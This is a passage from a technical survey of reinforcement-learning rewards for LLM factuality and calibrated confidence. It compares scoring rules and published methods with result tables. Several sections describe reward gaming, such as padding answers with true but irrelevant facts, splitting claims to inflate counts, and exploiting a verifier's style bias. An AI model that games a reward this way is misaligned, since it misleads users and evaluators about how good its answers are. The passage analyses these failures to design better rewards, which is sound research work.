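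Changing the weights changes the shape of the score. Wu and colleagues also tried a weight proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01 and 0.99. It emphasizes users who will accept almost any guess and users who will accept almost no errors. The total weight is infinite, so the thresholds have to stop at a small distance ε from 0 and 1 (ε here is a clip, not a cost per claim). The average, before rescaling, is then:

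true claim: ln(c/ε)  
false claim: ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε))

This is the log score plus a bonus for being correct. In this derivation, clipping with ε = 0.001 means that the designer ignores any user who demands more than 99.9% certainty.

The scale of the reward at each threshold also acts as a weight. If the designer draws t uniformly but keeps the original penalty of t/(1 − t), the average reward is c for a true claim and c + ln(1 − c) for a false one. This score is still proper, but at a stated confidence of 0.99, a false claim loses 3.6 points while a true one gains 0.99. Wu and colleagues avoided such extremes by keeping the reward between −1 and 1 at every threshold.

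The average also extends the menu of assertion, hedge and omission. Each possible value of c is one option on the menu, earning 2c − c² if the claim is true and −c² if it is false. Five options would look like this:

| Stated confidence | Earns if true | Earns if false | Best when p is | Oldquist claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or omitted) | 0 | 0 | below 0.125 | F |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.125 to 0.375 | none |
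| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.375 to 0.625 | D, E |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.625 to 0.875 | C |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | above 0.875 | A, B |

A hedge is worth using only if it risks less for each point it can gain, and each weaker grade meets this condition. Adding grades narrows the range each covers. With eleven grades, the best option is always within 0.05 of p, and rounding lowers the expected reward by at most 0.0025. On a continuous scale, the best option is p itself.

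At that limit, an honest claim earns p² on average. This is always positive, so if the reward adds up over claims, the model gains by stating everything it can think of. The claim about the death in Riga, for example, adds 0.01. The score rewards the model for labelling a weak claim honestly, and the reader or a later filter has to drop the claim.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

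Bani-Harouni and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, trained only the confidence that Llama-3-8B-Instruct stated. The model answered a question from TriviaQA and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was the clipped log score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The training algorithm, PPO, updated the model only on the number's tokens and treated the answer as fixed, so the model couldn't improve its score by choosing easier or deliberately wrong answers.

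On TriviaQA, training reduced the ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence score of 8 or higher. The strongest alternative was a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. It was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.817. Measuring agreement between ten sampled answers gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821.

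A further experiment used QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, which is closer to the problem of long answers. The model gave each of its answers a separate confidence. Training on this set reduced the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082, but the AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.695. Just a quarter of the answers were correct, so much of the improvement in calibration may have come from learning to state lower confidence in general. A model trained only on single answers reached an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.662 on QAMPARI, so some of the skill carried over to questions with several answers.

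Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. After the model was trained on TriviaQA, its ECE on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE hardly changed (from 0.282 to 0.293), though its AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model's answers and stated confidence together, using a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. Wu and colleagues later derived the same formula by averaging. If an answer has probability p of being correct, reporting p honestly gives an average reward of p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.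 Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score can replace the Brier score, (c − z)², if the bonus for correctness is large enough. The unclipped log score has no such guarantee and can give the model a higher reward for deliberately answering incorrectly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and sampled 32 responses to each question. In a third of the questions they removed one of the two paragraphs that held the answer, and in another third they removed both, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1.

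The table compares RLCR with other ways of training the same model. The last two columns are averages over six question sets that the models did not train on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
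| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness first, then Brier score on the confidence alone | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone raised accuracy, but the model gave almost every answer a confidence between 0.9 and 1, which made the confidence useless for finding errors. RLCR was about one percentage point less accurate on HotpotQA and had by far the lowest calibration error.

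The abstaining row tests the averaging argument. Half credit for "I don't know" sets a single threshold at 0.5, so the model only has to learn whether an answer's probability of being correct is above or below 0.5. When Damani and colleagues then told this model not to abstain and asked it for a probability, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, which in effect trains on every threshold at once.

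Training the confidence after the answers, roughly as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, gave good calibration but an AUROC of only 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got good results on TriviaQA starting from an ordinary chat model, which fits the first explanation.

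The written analysis of uncertainty improved calibration less than the reward did. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. The model trained only for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to write the same analysis.

Two results weaken the case for RLCR. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, a separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. However, the classifier requires a second large model.

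### Confidence in the steps of a solution

Rewarding Doubt and RLCR both score one confidence per answer. Wu and colleagues used the same reward as RLCR on mathematics problems and also tried to train a confidence for each step of a solution. They had labels only for the final answer, so they combined the step confidences into one number and scored that.

One version multiplied the confidences together. This assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but a bad solution tends to contain several. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the model gives each one 0.8, the product is 0.11. That is suitably low for the whole solution, but 0.8 is far too high for the faulty steps. The other version took the lowest confidence of any step, so the model could reach 0.11 only by giving at least one step that confidence.

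The minimum version worked better than the product version for individual steps. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, with GPT-5 judging each step, the AUROC was 0.617 before training, 0.741 with the product and 0.788 with the minimum. The smoothed ECE was still 0.258 with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, had a lower ECE of 0.130, largely because 89% of its steps were correct and it was confident in nearly all of them, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.719.

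This method works only when there is a final answer that depends on the steps. A biography has no such answer. Oldquist's birthplace can be right while the date of her first book is wrong, so the reward for this kind of text needs a correctness label for each part.

### A score after every sentence

Zhang and colleagues obtain those labels by checking each sentence against evidence. In LoVeC, their method of scoring sentence by sentence, which Zhang and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, a fact-checking model rates each sentence on the same scale as the answering model's own score, from 0 (completely incorrect) to 10 (completely correct), with the middle values for a mixture of right and wrong details. Dividing both numbers by 10 gives the confidence c and the factuality f, and the reward for an answer is:

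λ × average over sentences of [1 + (f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)) / R]

Here λ sets the overall scale and R adjusts the size of the log term. If every sentence is wholly true or wholly false, the reward is the log score.

With graded labels, the best confidence to state is the sentence's expected factuality, not the chance that the whole sentence is true. If a sentence gives both Oldquist's profession and her place of death, and the checker is likely to rate it 5, the best score to write is 5. Graded labels also make the log term favour sentences that are wholly true or wholly false over mixed ones. When the model correctly gives a 5 to a sentence rated 5, the log term still lowers the reward by 0.69, but it reduces it by almost nothing when the model correctly scores a wholly true or wholly false sentence. A squared difference between c and f would not have this effect, since it is zero whenever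 the two match.

The formula does not penalize a sentence for being false. Zhang and colleagues intend this, because they want the model to give false sentences low confidence so that a reader or a program can find them. A completely false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns as much as a completely true one with a confidence of 10. In Oldquist's biography, stating the death in Riga at 0.10 earns the same on average as stating the birth in Norway at 0.90. Claims D and E, which are closest to even odds, lower the average most.

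Zhang and colleagues' published code adds a small incentive to be correct. Each point of factuality adds 0.15, so a fully correct sentence gains 1.5, while the main part of the reward runs from about −32 to 32. A missing or unreadable score receives a penalty of 30. The code also clips the confidence at one in a million and raises the size of each reward to the power 1.5, to exaggerate good and bad results. Because of this last step, the reward is no longer strictly proper. Under the code's formula, ignoring rounding, stating 0.90 gives the highest expected reward for a sentence whose true chance of being correct is about 0.88, so the reward encourages slight overconfidence.

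Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It on questions about entities from WildHallucinations, a collection of people, places and things that users had mentioned in real chats. Both models first learned the format from examples. The researchers then trained one version further with GRPO, sampling new answers and scoring them with the formula. Using GPT-4o to check facts during this training would have been too expensive, so a frozen copy of the model checked them using search results or other evidence.

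Another version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from prepared pairs of better and worse responses. Both responses in a pair had the same text, but the better one used GPT-4o's factuality ratings as its confidence scores, and the worse one used random scores that differed from those ratings. DPO takes less compute to run, but these pairs contain less information than the GRPO reward, because a response that gives 9 where the right score is 10 is labeled worse, just like one that gives 0.

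The table shows results for Llama when each method scored the same fixed text. Rank correlation measures whether sentences with higher scores are also more accurate, with 1 for a perfect match. The biographies cover 183 people who were not used in training.

| Method | WildHallucinations: Brier | ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: Brier | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
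| LUQ (agreement between samples) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Examples only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

LoVeC improves on LUQ, an earlier sampling method, almost entirely in calibration. The GRPO version ranks sentences about as well as LUQ does, but its confidence scores match the sentences' actual accuracy more closely. It is also about 20 times faster because it needs only one answer. Averaging LUQ's score with that of the DPO version raised the rank correlation by about five points in most tests, so the two kinds of confidence seem to contain different information.

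The prompted model has a fairly low ECE on WildHallucinations but can barely rank sentences. Its scores happened to match the average accuracy of that set. On the biographies, where accuracy was different, its ECE rose to 0.241.

The trained model's skill depends partly on the scores it has already written. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores from the GRPO version, its rank correlation on WildHallucinations fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that the model uses earlier scores as an anchor when judging the current sentence. The earlier scores may also reflect how well the model knows the subject as a whole, which would help it score claims about obscure people but not find a single wrong date in a familiar biography.

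As the formula would suggest, training changed the scores but had little effect on the text. Average factuality was 0.72 for the original Llama and 0.73 after GRPO, and answers stayed at about 130 words. In one published example, the DPO version incorrectly writes that doctors treat stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, with antibiotics, and gives the sentence a 2. Because such errors stay in the text, the scores need to be accurate, and they aren't always. In an answer about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the same version gives an 8 to the false claim that court-appointed scientific advisers took over the task of evaluating experts. The last sentence of the answer, which gets a 10, correctly assigns that task to the trial judge.

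### Brier or log in practice

Three of these studies trained the same model with both kinds of score. The table reports discrimination as AUROC for Wu and colleagues and Damani and colleagues, and as rank correlation for Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Test | ECE, Brier type | ECE, log type | Discrimination, Brier type | Discrimination, log type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
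| Wu and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.955 | 0.894 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WildHallucinations | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.551 | 0.570 |

The Brier type did modestly better on single answers and the log type on sentences. Damani and colleagues also found slightly lower accuracy with the log score (59.5% compared with 62.1%), but on unfamiliar questions the ECE was 0.21 with either. Wu and colleagues used PPO for the Brier type and GRPO for the log type, so the algorithm could account for the gap. But when they dropped answers whose confidence fell below a threshold, and averaged over all thresholds, the log type improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more, which is the expected effect of its extra weight on strict thresholds.

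Zhang and colleagues attribute the log score's success to its being a proper scoring rule that sharply punishes overconfident errors. The quadratic reward is also proper, so of these two properties, only the sharp punishment can explain why the log score did better. The graded labels might also contribute, since the log score favors wholly true or wholly false sentences, which could have made the text easier to score. However, the log score also did better on fixed text.

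They also tried the linear reward, which came last with an ECE of 0.108 and a rank correlation of 0.543. That is still much better than theory would suggest for claims that are simply true or false, where the linear reward pushes every report to 0 or 1. With labels from 0 to 10, the best report under a linear reward is the median of the ratings the model expects, so a sentence that usually rates about 7 should still get a 7. With a verifier that labels single claims as supported or unsupported, the linear reward would push reports to 0 or 1.

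## Precision against the number of correct details

LoVeC changed the confidence scores beside the sentences but left most false sentences in the text. Most other rewards for long answers don't use stated confidence and are meant to change which claims the model makes. They combine the number of supported claims and the total number of claims into a single score. If the reward subtracts a fixed amount for each claim, the model can decide on each claim separately, but if it divides one count by the other, the value of a claim depends on the rest of the answer.

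### When one more claim pays

Let S again be the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. Precision is S/T, and its expected value is the claims' average probability of being true. Adding a claim therefore raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average so far. Under this reward, the best biography of Oldquist contains only the claim that she was a botanist.

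Several rewards in use add a constant k to the number of claims, giving S/(T + k). A further claim with chance p changes the expected score to (S + p)/(T + k + 1), which is higher exactly when:

p > S/(T + k)

The inclusion threshold is therefore the answer's current score. With k = 1, the score is smoothed precision, which Chen and colleagues at Meta use to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. VeriScore's F1@K has a similar form. It simplifies to 2S/(T + K) when S is no larger than K, so k corresponds to the number of claims expected of a full answer.

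The table gives the expected reward for Oldquist's biography as it grows, with the best value in each column in bold. The fourth column adds 0.1 × log(1 + S) to smoothed precision, as one version of the Meta reward does. In the last column, an answer scores 1 if it has no false claims and 0 otherwise. The values in these two columns are calculated as if each claim were true or false independently of the others.

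| Claims stated | Precision | Smoothed precision | Smoothed, plus 0.1 log(1 + S) | F1@6 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.980** | 0.490 | 0.558 | 0.280 | **0.980** |
| A, B | 0.940 | 0.627 | 0.732 | 0.470 | 0.882 |
| A to C | 0.877 | **0.658** | 0.785 | 0.584 | 0.662 |
| A to D | 0.808 | 0.646 | **0.789** | 0.646 | 0.397 |
| A to E | 0.726 | 0.605 | 0.756 | **0.660** | 0.159 |
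| A to F | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.686 | 0.622 | 0.016 |

Under smoothed precision alone, the answer stops after C, because the score has reached 0.658 and D has only a 0.60 chance of being true. With a log term weighted at 0.1, the answer also includes D, because adding it lowers smoothed precision by 0.0115 but raises the log term by 0.0149. The weight must be at least 0.077 for D to be included, so 0.01 would be too small.

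Under F1@K, the threshold for including a claim is half the current score, so it can't exceed 0.5 until the answer has K supported claims. Until then, the reward favors including any claim that is more likely true than false, which is a low standard for a question about drug doses. Setting K to 26, VeriScore's figure for biographies, lowers the threshold further. Claim F, with a probability of 0.10, then falls just short of the 0.117 threshold. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall stops rising, and another claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

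A threshold that follows the answer's own score can exclude likely claims about very familiar subjects and admit unlikely ones about very obscure subjects. Suppose the model can make 20 claims about a famous botanist, each with a 0.98 chance of being true. Smoothed precision is then 0.93, and adding a claim with a 0.90 chance would lower it. If every claim the model could make about an obscure botanist has a 0.30 chance, an answer with n claims scores 0.3n/(n + 1). This is always below 0.30, so another guess always raises the score, even though 20 guesses would contain 14 errors on average. A fixed penalty of 0.6 for every claim would admit the claim at 0.90 and exclude all 20 guesses.

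### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid short answers as well as false ones, and they built their reward from three parts:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The judge is the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two answers.

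The third part addresses a problem seen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that specific details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but told the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

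The inclusion threshold explains why such answers score well. A statement that is certain to be true always has a probability above the current score, so adding it always raises the score. If the model adds ten certain facts about botany to claims A, B and C, smoothed precision rises from 0.66 to 0.90. The threshold rises with it, so claim C, at 0.75, now lowers the score. Without C, the threshold is 0.915, and B lowers the score too. When ten such facts are available, the highest-scoring answer therefore gives only Oldquist's profession and the ten botany facts. A fixed penalty per claim would also reward adding those facts, but adding them would not give the model a reason to drop B and C.

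Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights on each part of the reward to see what each contributes, and averaged the results over six sets of questions. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on 3,000 questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

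| Reward | Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
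| All three, heavy detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the share of supported claims by 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the base model's answers more often than not. The number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0, although a precision reward doesn't directly reward detail. Padding answers with safe statements would produce both results.

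The second trained version supports the same conclusion. Compared with training on precision alone, adding a small detail weight produced 8.3 more supported claims and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the extra claims were correct. If the model had started to include details it was less sure of, such as D in the Oldquist example, that share should have been lower than before. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question.

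The relevance term fixed most of the problem and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. With it, the model won 54.4% of comparisons. A heavy weight on detail brought the problem back, and that version won only 45.7% of comparisons even though it made 88% more correct claims than the base model.

Chen and colleagues consider both the version without a detail term and the version with a detail weight of 0.01 reasonable. Their main model omits the term, so its reward has two parts instead of three. Direct preference optimization, with pairs chosen for precision and similar length, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons. The gain from GRPO was greatest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions checked by people, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2.

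No humans checked the answers. Different language models ran VeriScore in training and in testing, which reduces the risk that the trained model merely adapted to one verifier, but both stages used the same method of extracting and checking claims. A language model also judged the comparisons behind the win rate, and a judge that penalizes general statements may still miss other kinds of padding.

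### Rewards that compare the answer with a list

Counting claims gives the same credit for Oldquist's birthplace as for a remark about botany. Some researchers therefore list in advance what a good answer should contain. If the reward is the share of listed items that the answer covers, it is worth stating every claim with any chance of matching an item, so the confidence threshold for including a claim is zero. The answer about Oldquist would include all six claims. A list-based reward therefore also needs some penalty for errors and surplus text.

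Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, make the list from the model's own knowledge. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each training question from the base model, extracts the claims, and checks them against Wikipedia. It removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and uses the rest as the checklist. It also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim is true, so training needs no web searches.

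KLCF's main reward is a weighted sum of three numbers. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, but counts only the items that the answer either states or contradicts. Truthfulness is the small model's average score for all claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

Suppose the checklist for Oldquist has four items, each claim's chance of being on it equals its chance of being true, and the small model's scores equal those chances. This example leaves out checklist precision because it ignores errors that don't conflict with any item. With a weight of 1/4 on recall and 1/2 on truthfulness, adding D raises the recall part of the reward by 0.038 and lowers the truthfulness part by 0.035, so D is barely worth stating. E isn't worth stating at these weights, but it is when the two weights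 are equal. If only truthfulness is rewarded, the best answer contains claim A alone.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights and tested it on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and on LongFact. The win rate compares each trained model with the untrained model.

| Recall weight | Checklist precision weight | Truthfulness weight | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
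|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Checklist precision did not prevent errors when truthfulness had no weight. Precision on LongWiki fell slightly, probably because the checklist covers only part of what the model writes. Removing recall from the reward raised precision by much more, but the model covered far less and won fewer than half of its comparisons with the untrained model.

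KLCF's checklist may be more complex than the problem needs, since adding a simple count of claims to the FActScore reward gave most of KLCF's improvement over FActScore alone. Li and colleagues also trained a version of the same model that had already learned to reason step by step, once with a FActScore reward alone and once with FActScore plus the number of claims. FActScore alone gave a LongWiki recall of 0.472 and a LongFact win rate of 29.6%. Adding the count raised these to 0.616 and 70.3%, and KLCF reached 0.663 and 79.3%. In their tests, KLCF took about 2 seconds per answer during training, compared with 11 for VeriScore, but it first needed about 20 hours of preparation.

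The checklist also contains only what the base model already tends to say. If none of the eight samples mentions Oldquist's first book, a correct claim about it earns no recall reward. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express its existing knowledge honestly.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more common kind of list, the rubric. Each rubric item describes something a good answer should contain and is weighted by importance. The training questions come from RubricHub, a dataset with rubrics written by language models. The usual reward is the weighted share of satisfied items, which is a form of recall. After training with this reward on medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote answers almost four times as long as before and won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original model.

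Their alternative, FORK, divides the answer into units of about one sentence. A unit counts towards precision only if it is both factually correct and necessary for some item on the rubric. The reward combines this precision P with rubric recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. If every rubric item corresponds to one claim and all N items have equal weight, the formula becomes (1 + β²)S/(T + β²N). The inclusion threshold is then S/(T + β²N), which is the F1@K threshold with β²N in place of K. For Oldquist, with six items and β = 1, the best answer again contains A to E. A claim about botany in general matches no item, so it increases T but not S and always lowers the reward.

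| Training | Rubric recall | Precision | Win rate | Length compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Rubric recall | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric recall with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| FORK, necessity judged by a direct prompt | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The two general items require every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They made little difference, perhaps because two yes-or-no items carry little weight in a long rubric and can't measure how much of the text is unnecessary. FORK measures that amount sentence by sentence. With β = 1.25, recall was 35.8%, as high as with the recall reward, and precision was 49.0%.

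Ryu and colleagues also tried the plain average of precision and recall. Precision rose to 55.3% but recall fell to 26.2%, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other more easily under a plain average than under the harmonic mean.

Necessity was harder to judge than correctness. On 40 sample answers, the verdicts of the model that graded the training answers correlated with the majority verdict of three frontier models at 0.70 for factual correctness, but only 0.53 for necessity. FORK therefore has the grader match sentences to the rubric items they contribute to, and calculates necessity from the matches. By deleting sentences that this method marked as unnecessary, Ryu and colleagues could remove 40% of all sentences with almost no loss of rubric recall.

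FORK counts a true and interesting detail as surplus if the rubric doesn't list it. For example, if the rubric for Oldquist omits the expedition to Kamchatka, FORK penalizes the model for mentioning it, even if the model assigns it high confidence.

### Splitting, repeating and weighting claims

Every reward that counts claims also depends on where one claim ends and the next begins. Suppose that two independent facts each have a 0.9 chance of being true, and that the reward adds 1 for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim. As two separate claims, the facts earn an average of 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.60. As a single claim, they are both true with probability 0.81 and earn an average of 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21. The reader learns the same two facts either way, but a model gets a higher reward if it phrases them so that the claim extractor separates them.

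Splitting earns more for any two independent facts that are each worth stating. If each fact has probability p of being correct, splitting earns more when 2p − p² exceeds the penalty per claim. A fact is worth stating only when p exceeds that penalty, and 2p − p² is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. Splitting also earns more under the reward based on the Brier score, where an honest claim earns p² on average. Two separate claims at 0.9 earn a total of 1.62 on average, while the joint claim earns 0.66.

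Splitting raises the reward even more when the resulting claims repeat one another. If an extractor turns a single remark with a 0.9 chance of being true into four claims that are either all true or all false, as SAFE did with Longwood House, the reward with 0.6 subtracted per claim rises from 0.30 to 1.20. Repetition also raises smoothed precision. If the model says that Oldquist was a scientist, that she studied plants and that she was a botanist, each with a 0.98 chance of being true, smoothed precision for the answer with A, B and C rises from 0.66 to 0.77, even though the two extra claims add nothing that claim A did not already imply.

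A checklist or rubric limits how much repetition can raise recall, because each item counts once however often the answer states it. FORK extends this protection to precision. Each rubric item has one unit of credit, which the matching sentences share equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all items reaches a threshold chosen by the grader. If three sentences give Oldquist's profession and contribute nothing else, each gets 1/3. With a threshold of 0.5, all three count as unnecessary, even though any one of them would have passed alone.

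A reward that counts large units can also encourage a model to join statements together. Ryu and colleagues compared sentences with whole lines of text as the unit, using the version of FORK that judges necessity with a direct prompt. The model trained with lines wrote answers 34% longer than the one trained with sentences, and its win rate was 37.8% compared with 44.0%. One possible reason is that the reward doesn't penalize surplus words inside a necessary line.

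Importance weights address trivial claims more directly. Each claim has a weight w, which multiplies both its gain and its penalty. A claim then adds w(p − ε) on average, so the threshold stays at ε, but a trivial claim with a weight of 0.05 can add only a twentieth as much as a claim with a weight of 1. For smoothed precision, the designer replaces the two counts with sums of weights. Ten certain facts about botany, each with a weight of 0.05, then raise the score for A, B and C from 0.66 to 0.70, instead of to 0.90 without weights, and B and C remain worth stating.

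Such weights reduce the reward for padding but don't eliminate it unless trivial claims get zero weight. The weights also have to be chosen. KLCF drops unimportant items from the checklist before training starts. FORK takes its weights from the rubric but applies them only to recall, so every sentence counts equally for precision. Fixing the weights in advance prevents the model from influencing them. A judge that rated the importance of each new claim during training could cover details that nobody had listed, but the model might then learn to make trivia sound important.

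To make the model more careful about claims that could do harm, the designer has to increase the loss for a false claim relative to the gain for a true one. Importance weights don't have this effect because they leave the threshold unchanged.

### The case for a single pass or fail

An all-or-nothing reward avoids several of these problems. Two facts at 0.9 pass with a chance of 0.81 whether the text joins or splits them. A certain fact about botany leaves the chance of passing unchanged, so padding brings no profit. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, make the case for this kind of reward. (This is a different group from Chen and colleagues at Meta.)

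Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer at once against the eight most relevant passages. Because it doesn't extract claims, training is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

The verifier is instructed not to count information missing from the pages as an error, which makes a large difference for long answers. In the human labels behind VeriScore, the evidence supported 55% of claims and contradicted 2.8%. If those rates applied independently to each of 30 claims, an answer would have about a 43% chance of containing no contradicted claims, but only about a one in 60 million chance of having all 30 supported. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, so a reward that required support for every claim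 would rarely teach the model anything on questions that need long answers.

The same leniency lets through invented details that no page mentions. For example, the claim that Oldquist kept bees passes unless a page contradicts it. For a poorly documented person, the reward therefore favours details that nobody can check over recorded ones.

An empty answer also passes, as does "I don't know", so the reward alone would lead to very short answers. To counter this, training penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, whose answers are long. In one experiment, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001 but kept its detail at 0.003. The main experiments used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the right value seems to vary between models. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability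 fell by more than 10%.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests, and a language model judges the quality of the answers.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
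| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about 16 incorrect claims per biography and almost no correct ones. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have removed about five correct ones. The all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for keeping correct details, so the model must have kept them because of the penalty for moving away from the original model and some ability to tell weak claims from strong ones.

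The difference between the graded and binary rewards was small for long answers and large on AlpacaEval. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the model trained with the graded reward wrote irrelevant but correct statements and trivially true generalities. However, they mention no relevance term in their description of this reward. At Meta, rewarding precision without relevance also lowered the win rate, and adding a relevance term raised it above 50%. The drop on AlpacaEval may therefore be due more to the missing relevance term than to the graded score.

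Their other experiments suggest that a pass mark alone is not enough. They turned VeriScore into a binary reward by passing any answer that scored above 0.5, and quality still suffered. True statements about botany can still raise a weak answer's score above that threshold. Scoring the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict produced less relevant answers. Rating the whole answer from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Only checking the whole answer and giving a zero for any contradiction avoided these problems.

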